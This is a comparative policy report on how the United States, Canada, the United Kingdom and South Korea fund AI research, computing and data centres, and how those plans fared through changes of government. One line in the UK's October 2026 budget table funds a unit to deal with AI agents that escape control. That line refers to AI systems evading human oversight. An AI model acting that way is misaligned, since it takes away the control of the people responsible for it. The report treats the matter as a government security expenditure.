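Counties have another reason to compete for data centres, because they can often tax data-centre property even where the state has waived its sales tax. In one Virginia county, data centres provided almost a third of local revenue. Since the state bears much of the cost of the subsidy and the county gets much of the benefit, the state has a stronger interest in reform than the counties that host data centres.

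These tax breaks tend to last longer than presidential plans. In 2023 Virginia moved the exemption's end date from 2035 to 2040 or 2050 for companies that invest enough. Governors and legislatures can amend such laws, but companies will argue that they chose their sites because of the tax breaks.

Some states also pay for public computing. New York's Empire AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2024, is a computing centre at the University at Buffalo shared by a group of the state's universities and research institutes. The first plan called for about $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest in matching funds from the universities and private donors. The legislature approved the state's money that spring, and researchers began using a first, smaller machine within the year. The state has since added money for a larger one.

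California has moved more slowly on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill to include it in 2024, mainly because of the bill's AI safety rules, and signed a narrower law in 2025. The law tells a group of experts to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but like federal authorizations it doesn't provide the money, and even the design work is required only if the legislature funds it.

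### What the midterm elections can change

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

The outgoing Congress still faces a funding deadline on 11 December. If it passes full-year budgets, the first AI budget Democrats write will be for fiscal 2028, which begins next October. If it passes another stopgap that runs into the new year, they will also write the 2027 budget.

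A Democratic Congress may have only a modest effect on total funding. The Republican Congress has already refused to halve the science foundation's budget, and a Democratic one will presumably do the same. It might add some money, but Congress has rarely appropriated close to the sums it authorised under either party. The current authorisations end with fiscal 2027, so the new Congress has to decide whether to set new ones. The change could matter more for Genesis. Gil has courted both parties, but before agreeing to more money, Democrats may ask for guarantees that AI projects will not replace other research.

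Congress may have the most influence over money it has already granted. Its committees can demand records of delayed grants, and it can write deadlines or minimum sums into spending laws. The administration could still resist, and lawsuits over withheld funds can outlast the fiscal year in which a laboratory needed the money.

A new majority in Congress cannot cancel an executive order by itself. A bill to restore Biden's reporting rules, or to sell the Intel shares, would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump also still proposes budgets and directs the agencies that spend them. In July the White House told agencies to build their 2028 requests around its priorities, including new ways of awarding grants and closer work with industry, according to AIP. Congress can change the sums in those requests, but Trump's appointees will run the programmes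 until January 2029.

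## Canada: research money through an independent institute

Canada's federal government began the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 by promising C$125 million to a research charity. It has since added money for companies and computing, and in June 2026 it published a much broader strategy. The 2017 programme has not gone through a change of governing party like those that led the United States to rewrite its AI plans.

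### CIFAR and the three institutes

CIFAR is a charity that operates at arm's length from government and brings together researchers from different fields and countries. It started its first AI programme in 1983 and later supported Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind most current AI.

The federal industry department, ISED, paid CIFAR in instalments. CIFAR kept 7% for administration and a programme on AI and society and passed 93% to three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These figures come from the first federal evaluation, ISED (2022). Of the C$125 million, the largest part (C$86.5 million) was for research chairs, which are five-year grants to individual researchers. The institutes nominated researchers and CIFAR approved them. At one institute, 42% of the chair money went to graduate students and 40%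 to topping up the chairholders' salaries.

The provinces had influenced the choice of cities. Since 2002, Alberta had supported the machine learning centre in Edmonton that became Amii. Bengio's group in Montreal and Hinton's in Toronto were also well established by 2017, when Quebec promised C$100 million for AI and Ontario C$50 million for Vector. The federal government therefore strengthened existing centres. Vancouver and Waterloo, which also had many AI companies, did not get a national institute.

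CIFAR (2022) attributes some of the later growth to "major investments by provincial governments" but gives no total. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), the second federal evaluation, reports that each institute gets between 47% and 53% of its income from non-federal sources. This is close to the 50% target, but those sources include company contributions and fees, so the provinces' share is unclear.

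### The 2021 renewal and the compute money

The 2021 budget renewed the strategy with C$443.8 million over ten years.

| Purpose | C$ million | Funded until |
|---|---|---|
| AI chairs, research and training through CIFAR | 162.2 | 2031 |
| CIFAR's general research programmes | 48 | 2031 |
| Industry-led "clusters" that help companies use AI | 125 | 2026 |
| The three institutes' work with companies | 60 | 2026 |
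| Computing for AI researchers | 40 | 2026 |
| Technical standards | 8.6 | 2026 |

The total is three and a half times the first sum, but the original research programme did not grow in proportion. CIFAR's AI work gets about C$16 million a year, less than the C$25 million a year promised in 2017. Most of the increase went to other purposes, mainly getting companies to use AI.

CIFAR had received only C$66.1 million of the first C$125 million by March 2021, or about C$16.5 million a year. The shortfall looks more like the result of a slow start than a cut. CIFAR named its first 29 chairs in 2018, and the cost of a five-year grant extends well beyond the year it is awarded.

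In the second phase, the institutes spent roughly on schedule, but the computing project fell one to two years behind. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs shared computers for universities, had planned to spend C$2.9 million by March 2024 but spent C$1.2 million. Equipment was scarce, and the many organisations involved in the purchase took a long time to agree on how to share the chips. The clusters had received only C$21 million of their C$125 million by then and had two years left to use the rest.

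C$40 million had meanwhile become a very small sum for computing, because large language models needed so much of it. The 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for compute: C$1 billion for public machines, C$700 million to support commercial data centres and C$300 million for the Compute Access Fund, which pays part of companies' computing bills. Of the C$1 billion for public machines, C$200 million was to expand existing systems quickly. A year later, ISED reported that federal funding for new AI computing had "yet to hit the ground".

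### What the federal evaluations found

ISED's own evaluation branch wrote both reports. For the first, it interviewed 31 people, surveyed CIFAR researchers and examined five cases. For the second, it held 38 interviews, drew on five surveys and studied four projects. Neither report compares the chairs with similar researchers who did not get the grant.

The evidence on recruitment is positive but limited. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, 20 more than planned, and by 2024 there were 129. The Government of Canada (2022) describes more than 100 researchers as "recruited", but 50 of the first 105 were already in Canada and count as retained. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers supervised at the institutes nearly tripled in three years, from 504 to 1,431.

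Retention is harder to judge, because it depends on how many people would have left otherwise. In the first survey, 39 of 52 chairs had considered a job abroad, and in the second 61% had, but these figures don't show how many would have taken one. In the second survey, 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, but they had an interest in saying so. ISED warned in 2022 that many interviewees ran the programme or benefited from it.

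Canada's share of top AI researchers has also fallen. The Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that 10% of the most elite (the top 0.5%) worked in Canada in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022 the share was 3% and Canada ranked sixth. ISED says this is because other countries expanded faster. The top 0.5% is a small group, so a few researchers moving can change the ranking, but the fall is still awkward for a strategy built around star researchers.

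Commercial results were modest. Of the companies that worked with the institutes and answered the surveys, 53% had developed at least one new AI product or tool, 26% had created intellectual property and 6% had licensed any. Only 20% to 30% of the companies responded, and satisfied companies may have been more likely to reply. The clusters expected their projects to create 562 jobs by 2026, while a survey of project leaders suggested they had created about 162 so far. Late starts probably explain part of the gap.

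### Who profited from Canadian research

Critics argue that foreign companies made the money from research that Canada paid for. Rieger (2026) argues in *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?* that foreign companies, mostly American, have taken much of the capital, customers and revenue. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, makes the related point in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* that leadership in research has not raised innovation or productivity across the economy.

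The government largely accepts this. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the document that launched "AI for All", reports that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters abroad. ISED's evaluators also found that American companies dominate purchases of Canadian AI intellectual property.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that much of the loss came before it. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, four years before the federal money. They can also argue that a foreign laboratory in Montreal employs local graduates and pays salaries that Canada taxes, even if the profits go to California. ISED's first evaluation counted partnerships with Microsoft, Google, Samsung and Facebook as a success, and listed the freedom to hold a joint post in industry among the reasons researchers came to Canada. Canada also has its own AI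 companies, including Cohere, a developer of language models founded in Toronto in 2019. By the government's count, more than 3,500 Canadian firms develop AI and have raised over C$37 billion in venture capital.

The criticism applies more strongly to Canadian industrial policy as a whole than to the 2017 programme. That programme paid for people and research that anyone could read, so foreign companies were always going to use the results. Keeping more of the profits in Canada would have required Canadian investors and large Canadian customers, which research chairs cannot supply. Nobody has traced how much foreign profit came from the funded work. Among the chairs who answered the second survey, 19% reported spin-off companies, 18 in all, but ISED does not give the companies' locations or owners.

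### "AI for All"

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the new strategy on 4 June 2026. It aims mainly to increase the use of AI, with a target of 60% of businesses adopting it by 2034, up from 12% in the year to mid-2025. The strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*), and four items account for about three quarters of that total.

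| Item | C$ million | Existing programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | Yes, previously 300 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | No |
| Regional AI Initiative | 500 | Yes, previously 200 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | Yes |

The three top-ups come to C$1.25 billion, more than half of the total. They are additional money, but for existing programs, so the strategy is less of a new start than its launch suggested. Most of the rest is for health projects and health data. The institutes get C$130 million to turn research into companies, and the number of CIFAR chairs is to rise from 130 to nearly 200.

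The growth fund is the clearest response to the complaint about lost profits, because it lets the federal government buy shares in AI companies. Officials said in June that details would follow, and the fund does not appear to have invested yet.

The regional initiative moved faster. Seven federal development agencies run it to help companies adopt AI or bring AI products to market. On 13 October the government confirmed the C$500 million, to be spread over five years (Nichols, 2026, *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*). Applications opened in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba later that month, although the government had not said how much those provinces would get (EconoTimes, 2026, *Canada Opens Prairie Access to Expanded C$700 Million AI Program*).

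The expansion of the Compute Access Fund followed on 26 November. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers up to 80% of the bill if a company rents from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% if it uses another eligible provider in Canada. This difference strongly favours domestic suppliers. At the full rates, a company pays C$200,000 for C$1 million of computing from a Canadian-owned provider and C$500,000 from another. The Canadian-owned provider could charge up to two and a half times as much before the company would save money by switching, so some of the subsidy may end up as higher prices.

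The first call under the larger fund is for health and life science companies, which have until 4 January 2027 to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. The fund will probably do more for companies that build AI than for the adoption target, because cheaper computing power does not make AI more relevant to businesses that do not use it. Of those businesses, 78% told Statistics Canada that they could not see how AI would help with what they sell.

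According to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026), the autumn budget of 5 November proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, about 9% of the 5.5 gigawatts that the June strategy expects Canadian commercial users to need by 2030. The backing may take the form of loans or guarantees, which cost much less than building the data centres. Kervin (2026), in *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026*, puts federal IT spending and changes to the research tax credit at the top of the budget's technology measures. The tax credit, like China's research deduction, is open to companies in any field.

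### Why the strategy has survived

Canada has kept its AI strategy and institutions going, but it has done less well at delivering money and completing projects. No government has withdrawn the 2017 strategy, and "AI for All" expands its chairs programme. CIFAR and all three institutes still exist. The research money has arrived, though slowly, and much of the money for clusters and computing came late. By 2024, two years before the deadline, the chairs programme had nearly reached its target of 135 chairs. The large public supercomputer is still at the planning stage, with a target date of 2031.

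The Liberal Party has governed throughout, with Carney succeeding Justin Trudeau in March 2025, so no federal government has yet had to decide whether to keep a rival party's AI strategy. Alberta, Ontario and Quebec have all changed governing parties since 2017 and their institutes survived, which is a partial test of whether the institutes can outlast a change of government. However, the institutes' income figures do not show whether the new provincial governments paid as much as the old ones.

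CIFAR's independence probably helped keep the research programme steady. Ministers do not pick the chairs, and five-year grants are awkward to stop halfway. But CIFAR depends on federal money, and a government could let the agreement expire. Programmes can also survive without independence. Federal agencies run the Regional AI Initiative directly, and it has just received C$500 million more.

The original programme's low cost and the long Liberal government seem enough to explain why it lasted. The C$25 million a year promised in 2017 was less than 1% of what Canada's three main research councils had to spend in 2020–21, so a finance minister looking for savings had little to gain from cutting it. Broad party support is a weaker explanation. It is possible but unproven, because the opposition has never had to choose between funding the strategy and cancelling it.

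The newer commitments are much larger and lack that protection. A government that wanted to save money could keep funding the CIFAR chairs and cancel the growth fund or the supercomputer, which are both at an early stage.

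## United Kingdom: a supercomputer cancelled and restored

In 2023 the Conservative government promised the University of Edinburgh the country's most powerful computer. Labour dropped the project in August 2024, a month after winning a general election, and restored it ten months later. Canada's federal AI programme has not yet faced a change of governing party, so the Edinburgh project is better evidence of what happens to a long-term plan when a new finance minister looks for savings.

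### Ten-year plans and three-year budgets

In April 2018, Theresa May's Conservative government published an AI Sector Deal, an agreement between ministers and the industry about what each would do. The deal was worth almost £1 billion, a total that combined government and company money, as the Alvey Programme's had in the 1980s. About a third came from existing budgets. The deal paid for fellowships and doctoral training, and set up an Office for AI inside government and an AI Council of outside advisers. It was part of a wider industrial strategy, which Boris Johnson's government abandoned in March 2021.

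Six months later, Johnson's ministers published a National AI Strategy for the next ten years. They wanted to invest in research and skills, spread AI through the economy and decide how to regulate it, but they committed little new money. They also promised to review the country's computing needs. In March 2023 the reviewers recommended an exascale computer, which can do a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a set of machines with AI chips for researchers.

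The supercomputer grew out of a ten-year strategy, but its funding had to come through the normal budget process. British governments set departments' budgets in spending reviews, which typically cover about three years. The chancellor, the finance minister, adjusts them in a yearly Budget, and Parliament approves the money each year. The spending review in force in 2023 covered spending only up to March 2025.

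### The Edinburgh supercomputer

| Date | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Conservatives promise an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource | £900 million for both |
| October 2023 | They choose Edinburgh as the site | £800 million for the computer |
| August 2024 | Labour drops the computer and an expansion of the AI Research Resource | £1.3 billion withdrawn |
| June 2025 | Labour restores the computer | Up to £750 million |
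| July 2026 | The search for a supplier begins | |
| Early 2028 | The computer is due to start work | |

According to Times Higher Education's *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, many welcomed the 2023 announcement although it was unclear where all the money would come from. By the 2024 election, the Conservatives had committed £300 million to the AI Research Resource and announced another £500 million.

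Labour kept the £300 million because the government had already distributed it, and withdrew the rest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the previous government had allocated no money for the other projects in its spending plans, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper. That November, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, went further and told a parliamentary committee that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

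The Conservatives replied that DSIT had underspent its budget, according to the technology news site UKTN (2024). That was a weak answer, because money left over from one year cannot pay for a machine over several. But both parties' accounts can be true. Engineers were not due to start installing the computer until 2025, so most of the bill would have come due after the existing budgets ran out. The Conservatives had announced the money without budgeting it, so they could say that they had meant to provide it in the next spending review, and Labour could say that no department had it.

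The university had nevertheless acted on the promise and spent £31 million on a new wing for the machine. The Scottish Government also objected to the cancellation, but the UK government controlled the money.

Labour's other reason was less convincing. An unnamed government source told the Financial Times that the project made "little strategic sense" because it focused on scientific simulation rather than AI, as The Herald reported. If that had been the main objection, one would expect the restored computer to have a different purpose. Yet the uses listed in EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) include aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery, which are mostly traditional simulation. (EPCC is the university's supercomputing centre.)

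Lack of money is a better explanation for the cancellation. In the same week, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament about a £22 billion gap in the public finances for 2024–25. Cancelling the computer did little to close that gap, because much of its cost would have come later.

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He recommended expanding the AI Research Resource's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Starmer backed the plan, which strengthened the general case for public computing but did not restore the Edinburgh supercomputer.

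The spending review that June provided up to £750 million for Edinburgh, and Starmer had just promised an extra £1 billion for the twentyfold expansion, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. This time the computer was in a department's budget, since the review set investment budgets up to 2030. Reeves had also changed the borrowing rules to allow more investment, which made the £750 million fairly easy to find. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the increase in investment over this Parliament at more than £120 billion compared with Conservative plans.

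### Why the machine is still not running

The cancellation lasted ten months, and the government took another 13 months after restoring the money to start looking for a supplier. EPCC (2026) expects a supplier to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to be working in the first quarter of 2028. The exact design will not be known until then, but EPCC expects a large system based on graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, similar to the big machines that European countries have bought together.

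The building is further along, with its steel frame completed by September 2026, and EPCC reports that the project is on schedule. The computer room's power capacity will grow from 6 to 30 megawatts, with 24 megawatts for the computer itself. EPCC credits earlier spending by the university and a regional investment programme for making the site suitable. The site already had a large enough power supply, so the local preparations were useful even though the national plan stopped.

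In March 2026 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, named the delay in buying the computer as a notable problem. It added in *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags* that Britain has fallen behind its international competitors in supercomputing. The auditors credited DSIT with taking a more active role and setting clearer objectives for research infrastructure. They also found that universities need £5.6 billion of maintenance, about seven times the budget for the Edinburgh computer.

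The delay also affects researchers who use ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It was due to close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement opens. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, made that decision. Mark Parsons, director of EPCC, the centre that hosts both machines, calls it inexplicable. He has an interest in the matter, but a gap of over a year is a real problem for scientists whose work depends on ARCHER2. Parsons sees one benefit in the slow progress, as it has given researchers time to adapt much of their software to graphics processors.

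Labour left the money for the AI Research Resource in place because the government had already paid some out by August 2024, whereas it had not yet ordered the Edinburgh computer. Isambard-AI, the resource's largest machine, began full service in Bristol in July 2025 with that money.

### How AI Growth Zones work

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government tries to make it quicker and cheaper to build large data centres. Clifford proposed the zones in the 2025 plan. Councils, regional authorities, landowners and data-centre companies could apply, often together. A site needed a credible way to get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, about 20 times what the Edinburgh computer will have.

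By January 2026 the government had chosen five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Its version of sovereign AI is fairly modest. It accepts that data centres abroad will handle some British AI work, but wants the zones to provide enough capacity at home for the country to act independently where that matters most.

Electricity is the main thing central government can offer. A large data centre may wait years for a grid connection, partly because speculative projects hold places in the queue. Ministers promised to give the zones priority and to let developers build more of the equipment themselves. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) also sets out plans to cut electricity costs in areas with more wind power than the lines to the south can carry. The grid operator often pays wind farms there to switch off, so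 a new customer nearby can save money for the whole system.

The planned discount in Scotland is up to £24 per megawatt hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt hours, so it could save about £21 million a year. The discount in the North East is smaller, and a data centre at Culham gets none because the south of England does not have the same surplus.

English councils decide most planning applications, although the developer of a very large data centre can ask for a national decision instead. The Scottish and Welsh governments control planning law, business property taxes and training in their own countries, so ministers in London can offer cheaper power in Lanarkshire but cannot change the planning rules there.

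Councils also stand to gain. Each zone gets £5 million for local skills and AI adoption, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2025), and English councils can keep more of the property tax from new data centres. This funding totals only £25 million for five zones. The government is relying almost entirely on private companies to pay for construction.

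It is less clear how much residents will gain. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* cites a £10 billion campus proposed in Northumberland that would have 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested, not counting jobs in construction or at local suppliers. Still, a council that wants jobs could probably get them more cheaply, and tax revenue may be the better reason to accept a data centre.

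Building has been slow. North Tyneside, which contains part of the North East zone, granted ten relevant planning permissions in 2025, up from four in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. However, the area became part of a zone only in September, and many of the projects were already in the planning system. In South Wales, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at a campus in Newport, the first announced commercial commitment in that zone. These small numbers show that the announced investment totals are a poor measure of progress, but not that the zones have failed, because they come from the first year of a programme whose projects take several years. Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) describes a Guardian investigation that found British data-centre pledges "riddled" with "phantom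 investments", including money that may not be new.

In October 2026 the government again promised faster grid connections for data centres. *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports that many projects were stuck at the planning stage, and a connection does not help a project without planning permission. The government also asked more of developers in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which covers lower electricity bills, investment in local communities, high environmental standards, jobs and apprenticeships, and national security. Meeting these conditions may give residents less reason to object, but it also makes British sites more expensive.

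### New ministers and the October 2026 package

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in 2026, and Labour remained in power. Reeves was still chancellor in June, but John Healey had the job by the end of August. Kanishka Narayan, who had handled AI as a junior minister under Starmer, became Cabinet minister for AI.

Burnham's ministers kept the main projects. Narayan visited the Edinburgh building site in September and signed a steel beam. Healey kept the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state venture fund that Starmer's government had launched in April to buy shares in British AI companies. By June it had made three investments and given computing time to six companies, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. The first investment was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure.

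On 24 October Healey announced new AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and four days later the Budget confirmed a package of more than £700 million. The table combines the main sums from that announcement with those in Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

| Purpose | £ million |
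|---|---|
| Detecting and countering biological threats | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Unit to deal with AI agents that escape control | 40 |
| Cyber security for public services | 24 |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 |
| Research purchases from British AI companies | 60 |
| AI partnerships with regional mayors | 30 |
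| Chip design academy | 18 |

These items add up to £647 million, of which £479 million, or about three quarters, is for security. The other four items, which support companies, skills and regions, total £168 million. Healey's package is therefore largely a security programme, though some of the cyber money will go to British companies.

Reeves had given the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The new money adds half as much again. The biosecurity measures include £100 million for a laboratory that will operate as an independent non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in computing, access to models and technical help. The stated value of this support probably exceeds its cost to the donors, as with company gifts to the American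 Genesis Mission.

The Sovereign AI Fund gets £60 million more and will expand into robotics and manufacturing. Its £560 million is about a sixth of the $4.5 billion that private investors put into British AI in 2024, a figure cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to matter to a young company, but in September British technology executives asked Burnham for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026).

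The government also wants to be a customer. In August Healey launched a £100 million competition for British AI companies to work on problems in health care, security and other public services. A contract may help a start-up more than an investment of the same size, because supplying the health service can persuade other customers to buy.

The £30 million for regional partnerships will go to groups of English councils led by elected mayors, to help local businesses and train workers. The package also includes an AI centre in Manchester, which is part of Greater Manchester, where Burnham was mayor. The regional money is small, but it gives local government a role in spreading AI, in addition to its existing role in approving data centres.

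### What survived

The strategies have been short-lived. The 2018 deal was part of the industrial strategy that Johnson dropped, and Labour's 2025 action plan in practice replaced the ten-year strategy of 2021 after little more than three years. Burnham's ministers are still carrying out the action plan, but they have promised a 10 Year Plan for the country and a new spending review, either of which could change it.

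Of the responsible bodies, the AI Council has gone and DSIT has absorbed the Office for AI, but UKRI and the AI Security Institute remain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, Labour renamed it, and it has kept its funding under three prime ministers. It was already working when Labour took office, cost much less than the supercomputer and had support in both parties. Legal independence does not explain its survival, because it is part of a government department.

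Edinburgh never received the £800 million the Conservatives promised. Labour has budgeted up to £750 million and begun spending it on the building, but has not yet paid for the computer. The AI Research Resource did receive its £300 million.

Ministers said in January 2026 that they had met 38 of the action plan's 50 commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The count gives equal weight to very different tasks. The achievements that ministers listed included a supercomputer already running in Bristol, an agreement to buy more capacity for Cambridge and the choice of five growth zones, which will take years to fill with data centres.

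Budgets are tight again. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster, expects debt interest to cost an average of £14 billion a year more than it forecast in the spring, yet Healey added money for AI after Reeves had cut it in 2024. This may be because Labour was now looking at its own plans, or because the Edinburgh project by then had a proper budget and a half-finished building. One case is not enough to separate the two explanations. The government has not yet signed a contract with a supplier, so a chancellor could still save most of the money.

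## South Korea: research cuts and recovery under three presidents

South Korea's presidency has changed parties twice since the government published its national AI strategy in December 2019. The biggest setback for research came between those changes, when President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered a cut to his own government's research budget in June 2023. In Britain, by contrast, a newly elected party cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer.

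A South Korean president serves a single five-year term and has more control over the budget than an American one. Ministries draft it for the coming calendar year, and the National Assembly can cut items but cannot add to them without the government's consent. (A trillion won is about $750 million.)

### Moon's strategy and the 2020 spending programme

Ministers approved South Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) under President Moon Jae-in, of the centre-left Democratic Party. According to the OECD, its targets for 2030 were to rank third in the world for digital competitiveness and in the top ten for quality of life, and to add 455 trillion won to the economy through AI. The strategy contains 100 planned actions, according to *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy* (2019), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

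The Korean New Deal, a programme to revive the economy during the pandemic, followed in July 2020. Its digital part was worth about 58 trillion won up to 2025 and covered much besides AI. Its best-known AI project, the Data Dam, paid companies and temporary workers to collect and label data for training AI systems. That November, Moon said 12 AI graduate schools had opened, twice as many as the government had planned in 2018, and promised 100,000 AI specialists, as Ryu reported in *President Moon*.

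Yoon, a conservative from the People Power Party, took office in May 2022. His government dropped the New Deal name but kept the graduate schools.

### The 2024 research cut

The science ministry was due to finish allocating the 2024 research budget by the end of June 2023. Days before the deadline, Yoon told officials to start again and root out a "cartel" that he accused of protecting its own interests. In August the ministry cut the main research programmes by 13.9%, from 24.9 to 21.5 trillion won (Park, 2023, *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget*). The whole research budget was to fall by 16.6%, from 31.1 to 25.9 trillion won (Chiang and Ke, *South Korea sharply cuts R&D budget for 2024*).

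The Democratic Party had a majority in the Assembly but could only reduce the cut. The final research budget was about 26.5 trillion won, 14.7% less than the year before. The US Congress, which writes its own spending laws, could reject most of a much deeper proposed cut to the National Science Foundation.

The government publicly justified the cuts as a response to waste. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, said inefficiencies had appeared as the budget grew rapidly under earlier governments, according to Asia Economy's *The 'Shock and Haste' of Government R&D Budget Cuts*. State research institutes lost 10%, and ministries had to restructure the lowest-rated fifth of their projects. People familiar with the plan also cited a shortage of tax revenue, according to Park (2023), *Concerns grow over gov't plan to cut R&D budget*. Revenue in 2023 was about 56 trillion won below the forecast.

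AI did better than most fields. The ministry listed it as a priority, along with chips, biotechnology, quantum technology and space, and the government tripled its budget for international research. But this did not protect machine learning students whose stipends came from general mathematics grants.

The cut also reached laboratories unusually fast because agencies reduced the budgets of many projects already under way, and professors pay students from those budgets. By June 2024 some students had lost part of their stipends, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean PhD overwork culture ‘getting worse’ as research cuts bite* (2024). In *R&D budget cut could be the final straw*, physicists Kim and Go (2024) warned that early-career researchers would have fewer chances to start their own projects.

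Chiang and Ke reported that 1,200 new researchers were likely to lose their places. Asia Economy's *Minjoo Urges R&D Budget 'Restoration'* reported that the Democratic Party's research institute had warned of 18,000 lost jobs in science and technology. Both figures were forecasts, and the larger one came from a party campaigning against the cut. The evidence that young researchers suffered is convincing, but it doesn't show how many left science or how many of them worked on AI.

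The recovery began under Yoon. The 2026 and 2027 figures below come from Jung's *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (2026), and the 2025 figure is calculated from the growth rate in Jung's *내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억* (2026).

| Budget year | President when the draft went to the Assembly | Research budget (trillion won) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yoon | 31.1 | |
| 2024 | Yoon | 26.5 | −14.7% |
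| 2025 | Yoon | 29.6 | about +12% |
| 2026 | Lee | 35.5 | +19.9% |
| 2027 | Lee | 39.4 | +11.0% |

The research budget did not pass its 2023 level until 2026. Over the past 20 years it has grown by an average of 7.2% a year. At that rate it would have risen from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to about 41 trillion in 2027. Two large increases still leave it slightly below that level.

In June 2026 the government promised more than 200 trillion won for research over five years, according to Lee In-hee's *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표* (2026). That averages 40 trillion a year, slightly more than the 2027 budget. Such totals are not binding, and Yoon's government announced 170 trillion won for 2023 to 2027 about three months before he ordered the cut.

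### Lee's AI budgets

Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election in June 2025. His first budget proposal, for 2026, roughly tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won.

South Korea has at least four overlapping "AI budgets" for 2027. Jun (2026) reports the largest in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*. The second is the government total, calculated from the science ministry's sum and its share of that total, which Seo (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*.

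| What the figure covers | Trillion won | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centres and "physical AI", such as robots | 21.3 | Proposed |
| AI in all ministries | About 16.5 | Proposed |
| AI in the science ministry | 9.4 | Proposed |
| AI research only | 4.0 | Approved |

The first figure is 97% higher than in 2026 and the third is 84% higher. The largest item in the science ministry's plan is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Another 250 billion won is for free chatbots and AI agents that run on Korean models, with capacity for 10 million users a day.

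The chip industry is paying for much of this. South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers. The government expects 162.3 trillion won of additional tax revenue in 2027, more than a sixth of its total revenue, and proposed to put the money into a new Future Fund for growth industries and poorer regions. The People Power Party wanted to repay government debt instead. On 2 December the parties agreed to set up the fund but to limit the share of its spending that the government can change without parliamentary approval to 20%, rather than the proposed 30%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Any surplus may go towards government debt.

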